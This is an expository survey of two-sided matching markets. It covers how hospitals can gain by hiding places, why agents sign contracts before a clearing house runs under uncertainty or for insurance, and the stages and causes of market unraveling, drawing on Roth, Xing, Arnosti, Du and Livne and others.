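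A hospital sometimes gains by hiding a place that it would not have filled. Suppose X has two places and prefers applicant a to b, while Y has one place and prefers b to a. Applicant a prefers Y, and b prefers X. When the hospitals propose, X makes offers to both applicants and Y makes one to b. Applicant b rejects Y, Y then makes an offer to a, and a leaves X, so X has only b and an empty place. If X had reported one place, it would have made an offer only to a, b would have accepted Y, and X would have kept a, whom it prefers to b.

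This cannot happen when the applicants propose, because a hospital that ends up with an empty place never rejected an acceptable applicant, so removing that place changes nothing. *Manipulation via capacities revisited* proves that the applicant-proposing mechanism is the only stable mechanism that both prevents this and meets a technical condition called independence of truncations. A hospital that fills all its places can still gain by hiding one, as A did.

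Signing a contract fills a place that hiding would leave empty. In *Capacity Modification in the Stable Matching Problem*, Gokhale, Singla and colleagues (2024) restate a 2006 result by Konishi and Ünver. If a hospital always prefers a larger group of acceptable doctors to a smaller one, it cannot gain by hiding places when the applicants propose. Such a hospital would never give up applicants 2 and 3 for applicant 1 alone, but it might still sign applicant 4, since it would get two doctors either way. Gokhale and colleagues also show that adding a place to a hospital never hurts any applicant under deferred acceptance, whichever side proposes, so hiding a place never helps one. A pre-arranged match helps at least the applicant who signs it, if that applicant would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so the hospital can find someone willing to sign.

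The choice of who proposes therefore involves a trade-off. Letting the applicants propose rules out Type-1 contracts and the hiding of empty places. However, Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021) cite a result of Pathak and Sönmez that, among all stable mechanisms, this one has the most schools that can gain by manipulating it. When they count students as well as schools, they find that it has the fewest manipulating participants in total, because students can never gain by lying under it and this outweighs the extra schools.

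### How often a contract pays in a large market

Sönmez's theorem shows that a profitable contract exists in at least one market, but not that most hospitals will find one. Kojima and Pathak argue that such opportunities become rare as markets grow.

The gain comes from a chain of rejections. Suppose the applicants propose, and a hospital gains by signing someone whom the clearing house would have sent elsewhere. This person prefers the hospital to the place the clearing house would have given them, so without the contract they would have applied to the hospital and been rejected for applicants it liked better. The contract therefore gives the hospital someone worse than all of its usual doctors. It can only gain if one of its remaining places goes to a new doctor who is better than at least one of the usual ones. The new doctor cannot have applied before, because the hospital would have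 kept them. They must be applying now because a hospital they like better has rejected them.

In the first market, A's rejection of applicant 3 started a chain that passed through one other hospital and brought applicant 1 to A. But a chain ends as soon as a rejected applicant finds a free place or has no hospitals left on their list. When there are thousands of hospitals and each applicant lists only a few, a chain that starts at one hospital is unlikely to return to it with a better applicant.

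Kojima and Pathak prove a version of this for hospitals that submit false lists, hide places or do both. As the number of hospitals grows, the expected share that can gain, if all the others are honest, falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the applicants propose, that the length of their lists stays fixed as the market grows, and that their lists are random draws from a common distribution. That distribution can have any shape, so some hospitals can be far more popular than others. Hospitals can have any preferences, as long as each finds every applicant acceptable. The same reasoning applies to a pre-arranged match, which also benefits a hospital only if the chain comes back to it.

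Earlier evidence that most markets have few stable matches was not enough to show this. Nicole Immorlica and Mohammed Mahdian proved in 2005 that, in large markets where each employer has one place, almost every employer has the same partner in every stable match and so has nothing to gain from a false list. But X had more than one place, and although its market had only one stable match, it could still gain by signing d before the match or by submitting a false list.

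Real markets fit the assumption about short lists. When Kojima and Pathak wrote, the American clearing house for doctors had more than 20,000 students a year and between 3,000 and 4,000 hospital programmes, and a typical student listed about 15 programmes. New York's high school match had over 90,000 students and about 500 programmes, and around three quarters of the students listed fewer than 12. Gokhale and colleagues report that Roth and Peranson ran simulations on the American doctors' lists in 1999 and found that fewer than 1% of programmes could have gained by misreporting their preferences or understating how many places they had.

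The result assumes that the other hospitals are honest, and a hospital that expects its rivals to manipulate may have more reason to do so itself. Kojima and Pathak show that honesty by everyone is close to an equilibrium, meaning that no hospital expects to gain much by departing from it, but only under a further condition called *sufficient thickness*. They give an example in which the condition fails and honesty is not close to an equilibrium, even though each employer has only one place. Their theorem also describes what happens as a market grows without limit, so it is less reassuring for a small medical specialty, where every programme competes for the same few dozen candidates and a chain of rejections has few other places to end.

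## Two partners who sign before preferences are known

In the previous section, a hospital gained from signing early because it had other places to fill, and it could foresee the gain because it knew everyone's preference list. Now suppose that every employer has one place and that the lists are still uncertain when contracts are offered. Arnosti and colleagues proved that no clearing house can then remove every reason for its members to sign with one another before it runs, even under a strict test of which contracts count as gains.

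In their model, all agents agree on how likely each combination of preference lists is, and they decide whether to sign while some of the lists are still unknown. Once all the lists are determined, the clearing house computes the match from all of them.

An agent signs a contract only if its lottery over ranks stochastically dominates the clearing house's, in the sense introduced earlier. The test is this strict because a clearing house collects only rankings, so two people who know how strong their own preferences are can easily arrange something they like more than its match, and a theorem based on such deals would be unsurprising. As Ehlers and Massó (2007) point out in *Incomplete Information and Singleton Cores in Matching Markets*, dominance means that the agent would prefer the contract under every utility function consistent with their ranking. The test excludes contracts signed as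 insurance, in which an agent gives up some chance of a first choice to avoid a bad one (the subject of the next section). If neither lottery dominates the other, the agent stays with the clearing house.

### What a group knows when it leaves

A coalition *blocks* a mechanism if it has a rule that matches its members only with each other and gives every member a lottery that dominates the one from the clearing house. The rule may be random and may depend on how the lists turn out.

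When all lists are known (ex post), the only uncertainty left is any lottery that the mechanism runs. When none are known (ex ante), everyone compares the two rules using the same odds. The interim stage is harder to define, because an agent who knows only their own list can learn about the others' lists from their willingness to sign. Arnosti and colleagues imagine a moderator who asks each member separately whether they would prefer the coalition's rule, and who uses it only if all say yes. An agent's answer matters only when the others say yes, so the agent should compare the two rules only in those cases. A coalition blocks at the interim stage if each member says yes with exactly those lists that make the coalition's rule a gain, given that the others say yes.

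A mechanism is stable at a given stage if no coalition can block it at that stage, whatever the probabilities of the different combinations of preference lists. Because this includes the case where one combination is certain, ex ante stability implies interim stability, which implies ex post stability.

Any mechanism that always produces a stable match is ex post stable. Suppose first that the clearing house would choose one particular stable match. An agent whose lottery dominates a sure third choice, for example, never gets worse than third and sometimes gets better. So if a coalition's lottery dominated the match for its members, some outcome of the lottery would make a member better off and none worse off. By the theorem about the core, no coalition can do that to a stable match. The result also holds for a mechanism that draws at random among stable matches.

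Some mechanisms that usually produce unstable matches pass the same test. Arnosti and colleagues describe a market with three agents on each side and only one stable match, in which the clearing house draws one of the six possible matches at random, regardless of the preference lists. Everyone has a one-in-three chance of their first choice, so nobody will join a coalition that leaves out their favourite. The only remaining coalitions are a group of four and the whole market, and neither can improve the odds of all its members. Since a clearing house that produces an unstable match five times out of six can pass this test, one might expect a sensible clearing house to pass it under some uncertainty as well.

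### Six agents who know only their own lists

It does not. The proof uses the market with three workers and three firms from the section on deferred acceptance. Two of its pairs are mutual favourites, so the only stable match pairs each worker with the firm of the same number, and any mechanism that is stable ex post must produce that match. Swapping partners sends worker 1 to firm 2 and worker 2 to firm 1.

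| | Stable match | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 and firm 1 | first choice | second choice |
| Worker 2 and firm 2 | third choice | first choice |
| Worker 3 and firm 3 | first choice | first choice |

The stable match gives four agents their first choice and two their third, while the swap gives four their first choice and two their second. If everyone knew the preference lists, worker 1 and firm 1 would refuse the swap.

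Suppose instead that each agent's list is equally likely to be any of the six possible orders, and that agents know only their own. All six consider a contract that imposes the swap if the lists turn out to form this market, under any naming of the workers and firms, and otherwise copies the clearing house. An agent's own list gives no information about their position in this market, since a worker with any given list is equally likely to be in the position of worker 1, 2 or 3. In the cases where the contract makes a difference, the clearing house gives everyone a two-thirds chance of their first choice and a one-third chance of their third. The contract replaces the third choice with the second and leaves the odds unchanged. All six prefer it, whatever list they hold, so nobody learns anything from the others' agreement.

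No other mechanism would prevent outside agreements at these odds. If a clearing house sometimes separated two agents who rank each other first, those two could agree to match whenever they rank each other first. If it never separated such pairs, all six agents would gain from the contract above.

As Arnosti and colleagues acknowledge, the contract is very different from an informal agreement between a student and an employer. Six agents must hand over their lists and accept a result that two of them will want to overturn as soon as they see it. The contract also changes the match only about once in 1,300 times, because only 36 of the 46,656 equally likely combinations of lists are copies of this market. The theorem shows that some coalition can always gain, but in this example each member gains almost nothing.

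If a mechanism always produces a stable match, no worker and firm will both agree to sign with each other at the interim stage. Suppose a worker considers a contract with firm f. The contract guarantees at most f, so the worker gains only if they are sure that the clearing house would never assign them anyone better than f and might assign them someone worse. But whenever a stable match gives the worker someone worse than f, firm f must have a partner it prefers to this worker. The firm can therefore only lose by signing, so it will refuse.

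The core therefore differs from the set of stable matches under uncertainty, although the two are the same when everyone knows the preferences. Liu (2023), in *Matching with Incomplete Information*, reports the same difference in models where agents already have partners and are unsure of other people's qualities. A larger group can pool more information than a pair, even if its members rematch only in pairs.

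### Two agents who do not yet know their own lists

Medical students who sign two years before they qualify may not know which specialty they will want, and the hospital does not know how good they will be. Arnosti and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always prevent even two partners from gaining by signing outside it at this ex ante stage.

Their example again has three workers, 1, 2 and 3, and three firms, A, B and C. The preferences of four agents are certain. Worker 3 and firm C will accept only each other. Worker 2 prefers A to B, and firm B prefers worker 1 to worker 2. The preferences of worker 1 and firm A are still uncertain and independent of each other, with the following odds.

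| Chance | Worker 1's list | Firm A's list |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | A, C, B | 1, 3, 2 |
| 10% | B, A, C | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10% | C, B, A | 3, 2, 1 |

Worker 3 always goes to C. If worker 1 turns out to prefer A to B, and A turns out to prefer worker 1 to worker 2, a stable match pairs them and sends worker 2 to B. Otherwise, it sends worker 1 to B and worker 2 to A. Worker 1 and firm A could instead sign a contract now and match regardless of how preferences turn out. The next table compares the two results for worker 1.

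| Worker 1's list | Firm A prefers | Chance | Clearing house | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | worker 1 to worker 2 | 64% | A, first choice | A, first choice |
| A, C, B | worker 2 to worker 1 | 16% | B, third choice | A, first choice |
| B, A, C | either | 10% | B, first choice | A, second choice |
| C, B, A | either | 10% | B, second choice | A, third choice |

The clearing house gives worker 1 their first, second or third choice with chances of 74%, 10% and 16%. The contract gives 80%, 10% and 10%, which is better because it moves 6 percentage points from the third choice to the first. Firm A faces the same chances, so both sign.

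The contract leaves worker 1 one rank worse off in a fifth of cases, when worker 1 comes to prefer B. It prevents a two-rank loss in 16% of cases, when worker 1 prefers A but A prefers someone else. In those cases, a stable match has to let A take the worker it prefers, even though A gains only one rank and worker 1 loses two. Neither partner knows in advance which of them would lose, so both are glad to rule out that loss by signing.

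More generally, let each of the two unlikely lists have probability p. The contract then raises each partner's chance of a first choice by p − 4p², lowers the chance of a third choice by the same amount, and leaves the chance of a second choice unchanged. Both partners gain for any p between 0 and 1/4. The gain is greatest at p = 1/8, where the chance of a first choice rises by 1/16, or about six percentage points.

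The signers don't need the consent of worker 2 and firm B, but the contract makes both worse off by reducing their chance of getting their first choice from 36% to zero.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The contract has to be binding, because in 36% of cases worker 1 or firm A will want to leave for another partner who is ready to take them. If both were free to leave, they would end up with the partners the clearing house would have given them, and the contract would be worth nothing.

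The theorem also requires a mechanism to work at any odds. A clearing house that knew the odds in the last example could assign worker 1 to A, worker 2 to B and worker 3 to C every time, and no pair would have a reason to sign early. But this mechanism would produce an unstable match 36% of the time, and the organisers would have to stop people from rearranging it afterwards. The clearing house in this example therefore has to choose between early contracts and later defections. The result is stronger at the interim stage, since no mechanism is stable when all lists are equally likely.

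Arnosti and colleagues argue that agents can gain by contracting outside a clearing house even when the odds over preferences are not peculiar, so the rarity of peculiar odds does not explain why clearing houses survive. Their six-agent example uses completely random lists, and the example with two signers leaves only two lists uncertain. In another example, three schools always rank three students by the same test. Every student puts school A or school B first, with even odds, and puts school C second with a small chance δ. Student 1 or student 2 comes top on the test, and student 3 comes second with a small chance ε and otherwise last. According to the paper, A, B and students 1 and 2 can all gain by running their own market.

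This last example contains an arithmetic error. In the full market, A gets the lowest scorer only if the top student chooses B and the next student has the list B, C, A. The chance of this is δ/4, not δ/2 as the paper states. In the smaller market, A gets the lowest scorer with chance ε/2. The schools therefore gain only if δ is greater than 2ε, and the students gain only if δ is less than 2ε, so the example does not show that both sides can gain from early contracts when one side's rankings always agree.

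Binding contracts are hard to write, and Arnosti and colleagues suggest that agents may also be unable to find the opportunities that exist. In their three-firm market, for example, worker 1 can find the contract only by knowing the odds on firm A's future list and the preferences of worker 2 and firm B, and the gain is just six percentage points. Consistent with this, Ehlers and Massó cite a count by Niederle and Roth in which only three of about 100 markets and submarkets that used stable mechanisms had abandoned them after several years.

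*Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (2025) uses a different notion of stability from earlier work on matching before preferences are known. It studies a market without a clearing house, in which programmes make offers and applicants often discover what they want only after receiving them. When programmes can admit some applicants with a probability below one, a stable outcome always exists in an ex ante sense, in which each programme has an expected admission cutoff and the market clears on average. This does not contradict the theorem about pairs, because in this market each applicant chooses among the offers in hand, and nobody signs a binding contract before the offers come.

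Interviews reduce the uncertainty before the match. In *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (2026), a match is "interim stable" if all partners have interviewed each other and no two agents prefer each other to their partners, given what the interviews have revealed. This is a weaker condition than Arnosti and colleagues', since it concerns only pairs and a finished match. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2025), in *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets*, use the term similarly, for a match in which no two agents regret not having interviewed each other. In their large random markets, if the agents on the smaller side signal a modest number of favourites, the match is interim stable for all but a tiny fraction of agents.

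### When agents can misreport their lists

So far, all agents have submitted their true lists to the clearing house. In practice they can submit false ones, and an agent who is unsure of other people's preferences has to guess which false lists would lead to a better match.

*Two-sided matching with incomplete information about others' preferences* (Roth, 1989) shows, in Liu's summary, that when agents know only their own preferences, there is in general no mechanism with an equilibrium that always produces a match stable for the true lists. Under deferred acceptance, each proposer still does best individually by being honest, but a group of proposers can gain by agreeing to lie. Gale's example above, in which one worker could lie without ending up worse off and give two others their first choices, suggests why. If the three don't know which of them will lie without gaining, agreeing to lie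 improves the odds for all of them. The contract among six agents works the same way.

Whether honest lists are a reasonable assumption depends on the market. Ehlers and Massó prove that, under any stable mechanism, honest reporting is an equilibrium in the sense of stochastic dominance if and only if every combination of lists that might occur has exactly one stable match. The example with two signers meets this condition, so the case for signing early can reasonably assume honest lists. The market with six random lists fails the condition, because some possible combinations have several stable matches. The proof also does not address whether the six signers would report honestly to their own rule.

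Even when honesty is an equilibrium, there may be other equilibria. *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information* (Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) studies markets where firms propose and know everything, while workers know their own preferences but not the firms'. One example has three workers, three firms and two equally likely states, which differ only in how firm 2 ranks workers 1 and 3. Both states have the same single stable match, so everyone knows what it is. Yet in another equilibrium, workers 1 and 3 both leave firm 1 off their lists, and all the workers prefer the outcome to the stable match. In each state, one of the two gains by dropping firm 1, and the other could spoil the result by listing it. Neither lists it, because he doesn't know which state he is in and may be the one who gains.

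Fernandez and colleagues construct markets of any size in which adding one firm and one worker creates an equilibrium where workers move up their lists by about half the list's length on average. Uncertainty of this kind does no harm if all the firms rank the workers the same way, even if the workers don't know the ranking. Each worker then makes only one choice as the procedure runs, and has nothing to gain by lying.

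These results complicate the decision to sign early, because a worker comparing a contract with the clearing house needs to forecast which equilibrium the others will play. The unstable equilibria also leave blocking pairs, so some agents will have reason to rearrange the match after it is announced. But workers who expect an equilibrium that suits them have less reason to sign early.

### Uncertainty that holds a match together

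In the examples so far, uncertainty gives agents a reason to leave the clearing house. It can also keep them in an existing match, because a firm considering poaching a worker may fear that the worker is bad. Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2014), in *Stable Matching With Incomplete Information*, study a market with wages in which each firm knows the quality of its own worker but not of other firms' workers. They show that stable outcomes always exist and include every outcome that would be stable if the firms knew all the qualities.

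Liu's 2023 survey gives an example with three firms of quality 2, 4 and 5 and three workers of quality 1, 2 and 3. A worker of quality w at a firm of quality f produces wf, which the two share equally before any payment. In the current match, firm 2 employs worker 1, firm 4 employs worker 3 and pays the worker an extra 2, and firm 5 employs worker 2, who pays the firm 2.

Worker 2 earns 3 and firm 4 earns 4, while together they could produce 8. If firm 4 knew the worker's quality, the two would leave their current partners for each other. But firm 4 knows only that it employs the worker of quality 3, so the worker it wants to poach might be worker 1. A worker of quality 1 in that position would be even keener to move and would accept a lower wage, so firm 4 can't infer the worker's quality from their eagerness to move.

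If firm 4's fear were right, firm 5 would be employing worker 1 and would know it. Any other worker would be better for firm 5, and it could profitably hire the one at firm 2. Since firm 5 has not done so, firm 4 can conclude that the worker it wants has quality 2, and it makes the offer. Liu and colleagues repeat this reasoning for all firms until they can rule out nothing more, and they treat the remaining outcomes as stable.

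The firms in this model leave only if they gain under every belief that survives the reasoning, which makes leaving difficult. By contrast, according to a review in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025), Lazarova and Dimitrov let a pair leave if each partner sees any chance of gaining, so very few matches are stable. Letting partners test each other before leaving also makes fewer matches stable. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) allows such tests and finds that stable matches still always exist, and that they approach those that would be stable under full information as the tests become perfect and free.

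Li (2026), in *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers*, shows that the rural hospitals theorem, by which the same agents find partners in every stable match, can fail when wages affect which types of worker accept a job. In Li's example there are two firms and one worker, who is of one of two types. Whichever firm employs the worker makes a profit, and the other makes none. The rival's cheapest offer would attract only the type it does not want, and an offer good enough for both types would cost too much. This holds whichever firm employs the worker, so both outcomes are stable, and a firm that fails to hire in one may prefer the other. If the worker's type instead raises or lowers the value of every job by the same amount, a wage can no longer attract one type without the other, and a firm that fails to hire in one stable outcome earns nothing in any other.

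Announcing a match can reveal information about the students. *Two-sided matching with interdependent values* (Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky, 2007) considers schools that each hold some evidence about every student. If a rival's choice suggests that a student is better than a school had thought, the school may want to make a new offer. When all the schools see the whole match, there may be no stable mechanism, even if the students rank the schools identically. When each school sees only its own student, and the students agree on the ranking, a stable mechanism exists in which the schools choose in order from the most popular down. Publishing the whole match can therefore make a clearing house unstable, and a school that expects this may take it into account when deciding whether to sign early.

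### Groups that can pay each other

Arnosti and colleagues see a close parallel to their result in work on markets with money. Peivandi and Vohra (2017), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, study an exchange where each buyer wants one unit of a good, each seller has one, and each trader alone knows what the good is worth to them. A rival organiser invites some of the traders to deal elsewhere. As at the interim stage above, each invited trader considers what the others' acceptance reveals.

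A simple rival offer is enough to break up an exchange. Suppose an exchange with one buyer and one seller fixes a price of $60, and the good is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to each of them. The organiser of a rival deal offers the seller $50 and charges the buyer $50.50. Any buyer who would pay $50.50 is glad to accept. If the buyer accepts, the seller knows that the good is worth at least $50.50 to the buyer, but there is only an 81% chance that such a buyer would pay $60. A seller to whom the good is worth nothing can therefore expect about $48.50 from the exchange and is better off with a certain $50. The same is true of any seller who values the good at less than about $7.90. The organiser keeps the 50-cent difference and so has a reason to make the offer.

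Under Peivandi and Vohra's conditions, no offer of this kind can break up the exchange if the exchange fixes the price at $50. But the right price depends on how the traders' values are distributed. Peivandi and Vohra prove that if an exchange never subsidises trade, makes honesty every trader's best policy and has rules that ignore this distribution, it is vulnerable to a profitable rival for some distribution. The marriage market has the same weakness in the example with two signers, because a clearing house could prevent early contracts only by tailoring its match to the odds of different preferences.

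A market's rules alone do not determine whether it resists such rivals, since only some equilibria of a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, do so. Size also helps, because with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a suitable posted price, the organiser's expected profit shrinks as the market grows, though it reaches zero only in the limit. *Coexistence of Centralized and Decentralized Markets* (2021) finds, in a model, that a central marketplace and outside trade can both remain active if rivals may use only certain kinds of offer.

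## Early contracts as insurance

The more common explanation of early contracts is insurance against a bad match. Arnosti and colleagues illustrate it with a market of three workers and three firms. Workers 2 and 3 rank the firms 1, 2, 3, and firms 2 and 3 rank the workers 1, 2, 3. Worker 1 and firm 1 usually rank the other side in the same order. But with a small probability p worker 1 likes firm 3 best, and with the same probability, independently, firm 1 likes worker 3 best. Each case has only one stable match.

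| Worker 1's favourite | Firm 1's favourite | Chance | Worker 2 gets | Firm 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firm 1 | worker 1 | (1 − p)² | firm 2, second choice | worker 2, second choice |
| firm 3 | worker 1 | p(1 − p) | firm 1, first choice | worker 3, third choice |
| firm 1 | worker 3 | p(1 − p) | firm 3, third choice | worker 1, first choice |
| firm 3 | worker 3 | p² | firm 2, second choice | worker 2, second choice |

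If p is 0.2, the clearing house gives worker 2 and firm 2 each a 16% chance of their first choice, a 68% chance of their second and a 16% chance of their third. A contract between them guarantees both their second choice. Neither lottery dominates the other, but they gain from the contract if they value their second choice more than the average of their first and third. If the three are worth 10, 8 and 1, for example, the clearing house gives each of them 7.2 on average and the contract gives them 8. The size of p affects how much they gain, but not whether they gain.

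Worker 2 and firm 2 already know their own preferences, and under the strict test of the previous section no such pair would both sign. They sign here because both are *risk averse*, meaning they prefer a sure middling partner to a gamble on a better or worse one. Their contract shifts risk to others. Worker 1 and firm 1 each get a partner one rank worse in 16% of cases, while worker 3 and firm 3 get a partner one rank better equally often.

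### Four stages of unraveling

Roth and Xing found that the markets in their survey tended to go through the same four stages.

1. The market begins small, with few problems of timing, and then unravels as it grows. This took more than fifty years in some markets and fewer than ten in others.
2. An organisation sets a date before which nobody may make offers. Some employers ignore it. If they all respect it, they make their offers in a rush.
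3. A central procedure replaces individual offers. It may be a clearing house or, in professional sport, a draft in which the teams take turns to choose players.
4. Hiring starts to move ahead of the central procedure.

Some markets skip a stage, and others go back to the first one. Early contracting is much older than professional labour markets. In medieval Norwich, a rule barred anyone from buying provisions before the cathedral bell had rung for mass. The most extreme case Roth and Xing found was marriage among the Arunta people of Australia, where two fathers could agree that one man's infant son would marry a future daughter of the other man's infant daughter.

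American federal judges tried to stop the early hiring of law clerks by agreeing on a common date, but early hiring resumed. In the 1950s judges hired students at the end of their third and final year of law school, but by 1990 many hired in the middle of the second year. Most of the regional appeals courts then agreed to make no offers before noon on 1 May 1990, and to give students an hour to reply. A few judges called early, and the students they called phoned other judges whom they preferred. By 12:15 the judges of the District of Columbia circuit, the most prestigious, had almost finished hiring. In a survey afterwards, 52 of 65 appeals judges said that some applicants they had wanted to interview already had a clerkship before the agreed time.

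Alex Kozinski, a judge on the Ninth Circuit in the West, opposed such deadlines. He argued that they favour judges who have prestige, seniority or a court near the best law schools, and that other judges need early offers to "entice applicants into ending the anxiety and uncertainty by accepting early." These judges use the insurance that an early offer provides to compete for applicants.

### How one early offer leads to others

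Roth and Xing built an example that fits Kozinski's argument. Three firms agree on how to rank three workers, and the workers agree on how to rank the firms. The best worker is worth 4 to any firm, the second 2 and the third 1. The best firm is worth 10 to any worker, the second 9 and the third 1. The workers are still students, and their final ranking is uncertain. Each has a two-thirds chance of finishing in their present place and a one-sixth chance of finishing in each of the other two.

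If everyone waits, the clearing house matches the best worker with the best firm, the second-best with the second-best, and the third with the third. The student now in first place can then expect a job worth 8.33 on average, and the second-best firm will get a worker worth 2. If that firm offers the student a contract now, the student accepts, because the job is worth 9 for certain. The firm can then expect a worker worth 3.17 instead of 2, because the student has a two-in-three chance of turning out to be the best worker, who would otherwise go to the best firm.

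The student signs to insure against a one-in-six chance of ending up at the third firm. The second firm takes on risk to compete for a worker it would otherwise lose. The contract depends on the numbers Roth and Xing chose, since the student would refuse if the second firm were worth less than 8.2.

The best firm would prefer everyone to wait, because it would then get the best worker, worth 4. Once the second firm makes early offers, waiting is worth only 2.67 to the best firm, because two times out of three the best worker will already have signed elsewhere. If it signs the leading student early instead, it can expect 3.17. In the resulting equilibrium, all three firms hire early, and each takes the student whose current rank matches its own. The best firm is worse off than if everyone had waited, and so is the third-ranked student, whose expected value falls from 3.83 to 1. The other two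 firms and two students gain.

Early hiring can also leave everyone worse off. In another of Roth and Xing's examples, the students' preferences depend on how they turn out. A student who proves bad at litigation, for instance, no longer wants to work for a firm of litigators. All the firms still hire early, and every firm and student does worse than if all had waited. The best firm's expected value falls from 10 to 7.4.

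Early moves spread in these examples because each one makes waiting less attractive to someone else. According to Du and Livne's *Rigidity of Transfers and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (2016), this feedback causes the unraveling in Echenique and Pereyra's (2016) model.

The second firm goes early because it wants the same worker as the best firm. If it preferred the worker who finishes second, it would get its favourite by waiting. *Unravelling in Two-Sided Matching Markets and Similarity of Preferences* (Halaburda, 2007) shows more generally that, under a mechanism that always produces a stable match, unraveling occurs more often when preferences are more alike. When many firms want the same few workers, some would rather choose early under uncertainty than compete for them later.

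Halaburda also finds that when a stable mechanism fails to stop early hiring, some unstable mechanism would stop it and be preferable. To see how this can happen, suppose that in one of Roth and Xing's examples the second-best worker is worth 3.67 to the best firm instead of 2. The clearing house ignores all preference lists and sends the second-best worker to the best firm and the best worker to the second firm. This match is unstable because the best firm and the best worker would rather have each other. However, the best firm gets 3.67 by waiting, compared with an expected 3.44 from hiring the leading student early. The second firm gets the best worker by waiting, and no student will accept an early offer from the third firm. Everyone therefore waits, provided that the clearing house can enforce the match afterwards.

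### Fixed and flexible pay

Li and Rosen (1998) and Suen (2000) studied early contracts in markets where the two sides can bargain over pay. According to Arnosti and colleagues, agents in these models can sign before or after the relevant information comes out, and sign early only if they are risk-averse.

Du and Livne explain that if everyone waits and pay then settles at a stable level, any worker and firm must together earn at least as much as they could produce as a pair, because otherwise they would leave their partners for each other. This holds however the uncertainty turns out, so it also holds on average. An early contract therefore cannot raise both signers' average incomes. It can only make their incomes steadier, so only people who dislike risk have a reason to sign one.

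This argument fails when pay is fixed. In Du and Livne's model, nobody is risk-averse, but some pairs still want to sign early. Workers and firms each have a quality between 0 and 1, and each agent's payoff is the quality of their partner. Some agents are already in the market and know each other's qualities. Others will arrive later, and a clearing house will then match the best worker with the best firm, the second-best with the second-best, and so on.

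Suppose that a worker and a firm, both of quality 0.6, can sign with each other now or wait until one more worker and one more firm arrive, each with a quality drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If both newcomers are better or both are worse, the original two still match with each other. There is a 24% chance that the new worker is better and the new firm is worse, in which case the original worker matches with the new firm, whose quality averages 0.3. It is equally likely that the new worker is worse and the new firm is better, in which case the original worker matches with a firm whose quality averages 0.8. The average loss of 0.3 is larger than the average gain of 0.2, so the worker's expected match from waiting has quality 0.576, and the worker prefers a certain 0.6. The same is true for the firm, so they sign now. If both had quality 0.4, the average gain would be larger than the average loss,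 and they would wait.

Du and Livne call this "endogenous risk aversion" in *Chaos and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (2010), an earlier version of their paper. It affects 9.7% of possible pairs in this small market and persists in large ones. As the number of agents already present grows, the expected share who want to sign early, if everyone else waits, approaches at least a quarter. A newcomer can push a worker slightly up or down the ranking, with roughly equal chances. The worker therefore prefers to sign with the firm of equal rank now if that firm is closer in quality to the firms just above it than to those just below. This is true about half the time, and the same holds independently for the firm, so both want to sign early in about a quarter of cases.

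The quarter who want to sign do not settle into a steady arrangement either. Suppose the market contains a pair of quality 0.6 and a pair of quality 0.4, and one worker and one firm have yet to arrive.

- If the top pair waits, the bottom pair can rise no higher than 0.6. It expects 0.392 and signs.
- If the bottom pair has signed, the top pair loses its fallback. It expects 0.576 and signs.
- If the top pair has signed, the bottom pair expects 0.424 and waits.
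- If the bottom pair waits, the top pair expects 0.608 and waits.

Whatever one pair chooses, the other has a reason to respond in a way that makes the first pair want to change its choice. Here an early contract by the top pair makes the bottom pair more willing to wait, so early hiring does not always spread as it does in Roth and Xing's example. Only about 1% of markets with two original pairs are unstable in this way. But Du and Livne prove that, with one new worker and one new firm, the probability of this instability approaches 100% as the market grows.

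Du and Livne conclude that flexible pay would remove the incentives to sign early, provided that the clearing house itself can set it. If only those who sign early can bargain over pay, the opportunities for early contracts generally grow.

Roth and Xing reach a less hopeful result about flexible pay by allowing an early offer to change the later market. Suppose that a worker is worth $100 to firm A and $80 to firm B, and that the clearing house sets the lowest stable wage. If everyone waits, A hires the worker for $80, the least that keeps B from bidding more, and B gets nothing. Now suppose that B offers $50 early and will not bid again if the worker refuses. Without B's bid the later wage would fall to zero, so the worker accepts, even though nobody in this example is risk-averse, and B makes $30. The two results differ because Roth and Xing assume that a firm whose early offer fails will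 not come back.

### An experiment on supply and demand

Niederle, Roth and Ünver (2013) argue in *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply* that a shortage of candidates alone cannot explain unraveling, although people in markets that unravel often blame one. For a market to unravel, employers must want to make early offers and workers must want to accept them, but workers who know that they are scarce have no reason to accept early.

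In the laboratory market, half of the firms and a third of the workers are of high quality, and the rest are of low quality. Each partner in a match earns 36 points if both are of high quality, 26 if only one is, and 20 if neither is, plus or minus a small random amount. Anyone left without a partner earns nothing. Firms can make offers in four early periods and four late ones, and workers must accept or refuse immediately. Everyone knows the firms' qualities from the start but learns the workers' qualities only when the late periods begin.

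One experimental market has four firms and six workers, and two of each are high quality. There are more workers than jobs but fewer high-quality workers than jobs, which the experimenters call *comparable* demand and supply. If everyone waits, a worker has equal chances of earning 36 points, 20 points or nothing, an average of 18.7. An early offer from a low-quality firm is worth 22 on average. The firm gains too, because it expects 22 points from an early hire and only 20 from the low-quality worker it would get by waiting. High-quality firms do better to wait. Even if both low-quality firms hire early and possibly take high-quality workers, each high-quality firm has a two-in-three chance of a high-quality worker later, against one in three if it hires early.

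With eight firms and six workers, every worker can find a job later, so workers should refuse early offers from low-quality firms. With four firms and twelve workers, even a low-quality firm can hire a good worker later, so it should wait. Student participants played the market twenty times in a row, and the table gives median results for the last five rounds. Efficiency is 0% for random pairing and 100% for the best possible match.

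| Firms | Workers | Demand and supply | Low-quality firms hiring early | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | comparable | 100% | 57% |
| 8 | 12 | comparable | 87.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 12 | too many workers | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | too many firms | 0% | 100% |

The high-quality firms had a median of 0% in all four markets. (For the market with too many workers, the paper's text at one point attributes the 25% to the high-quality firms instead.) If a shortage of workers caused unraveling, it should have been worst in the market with eight firms and six workers, but it disappeared there. Low-quality firms in that market kept making early offers, and workers accepted a quarter of them in the first five rounds and none in the last five. Crowding does not explain the results either, since the small comparable market had the fewest participants and the most early hiring.

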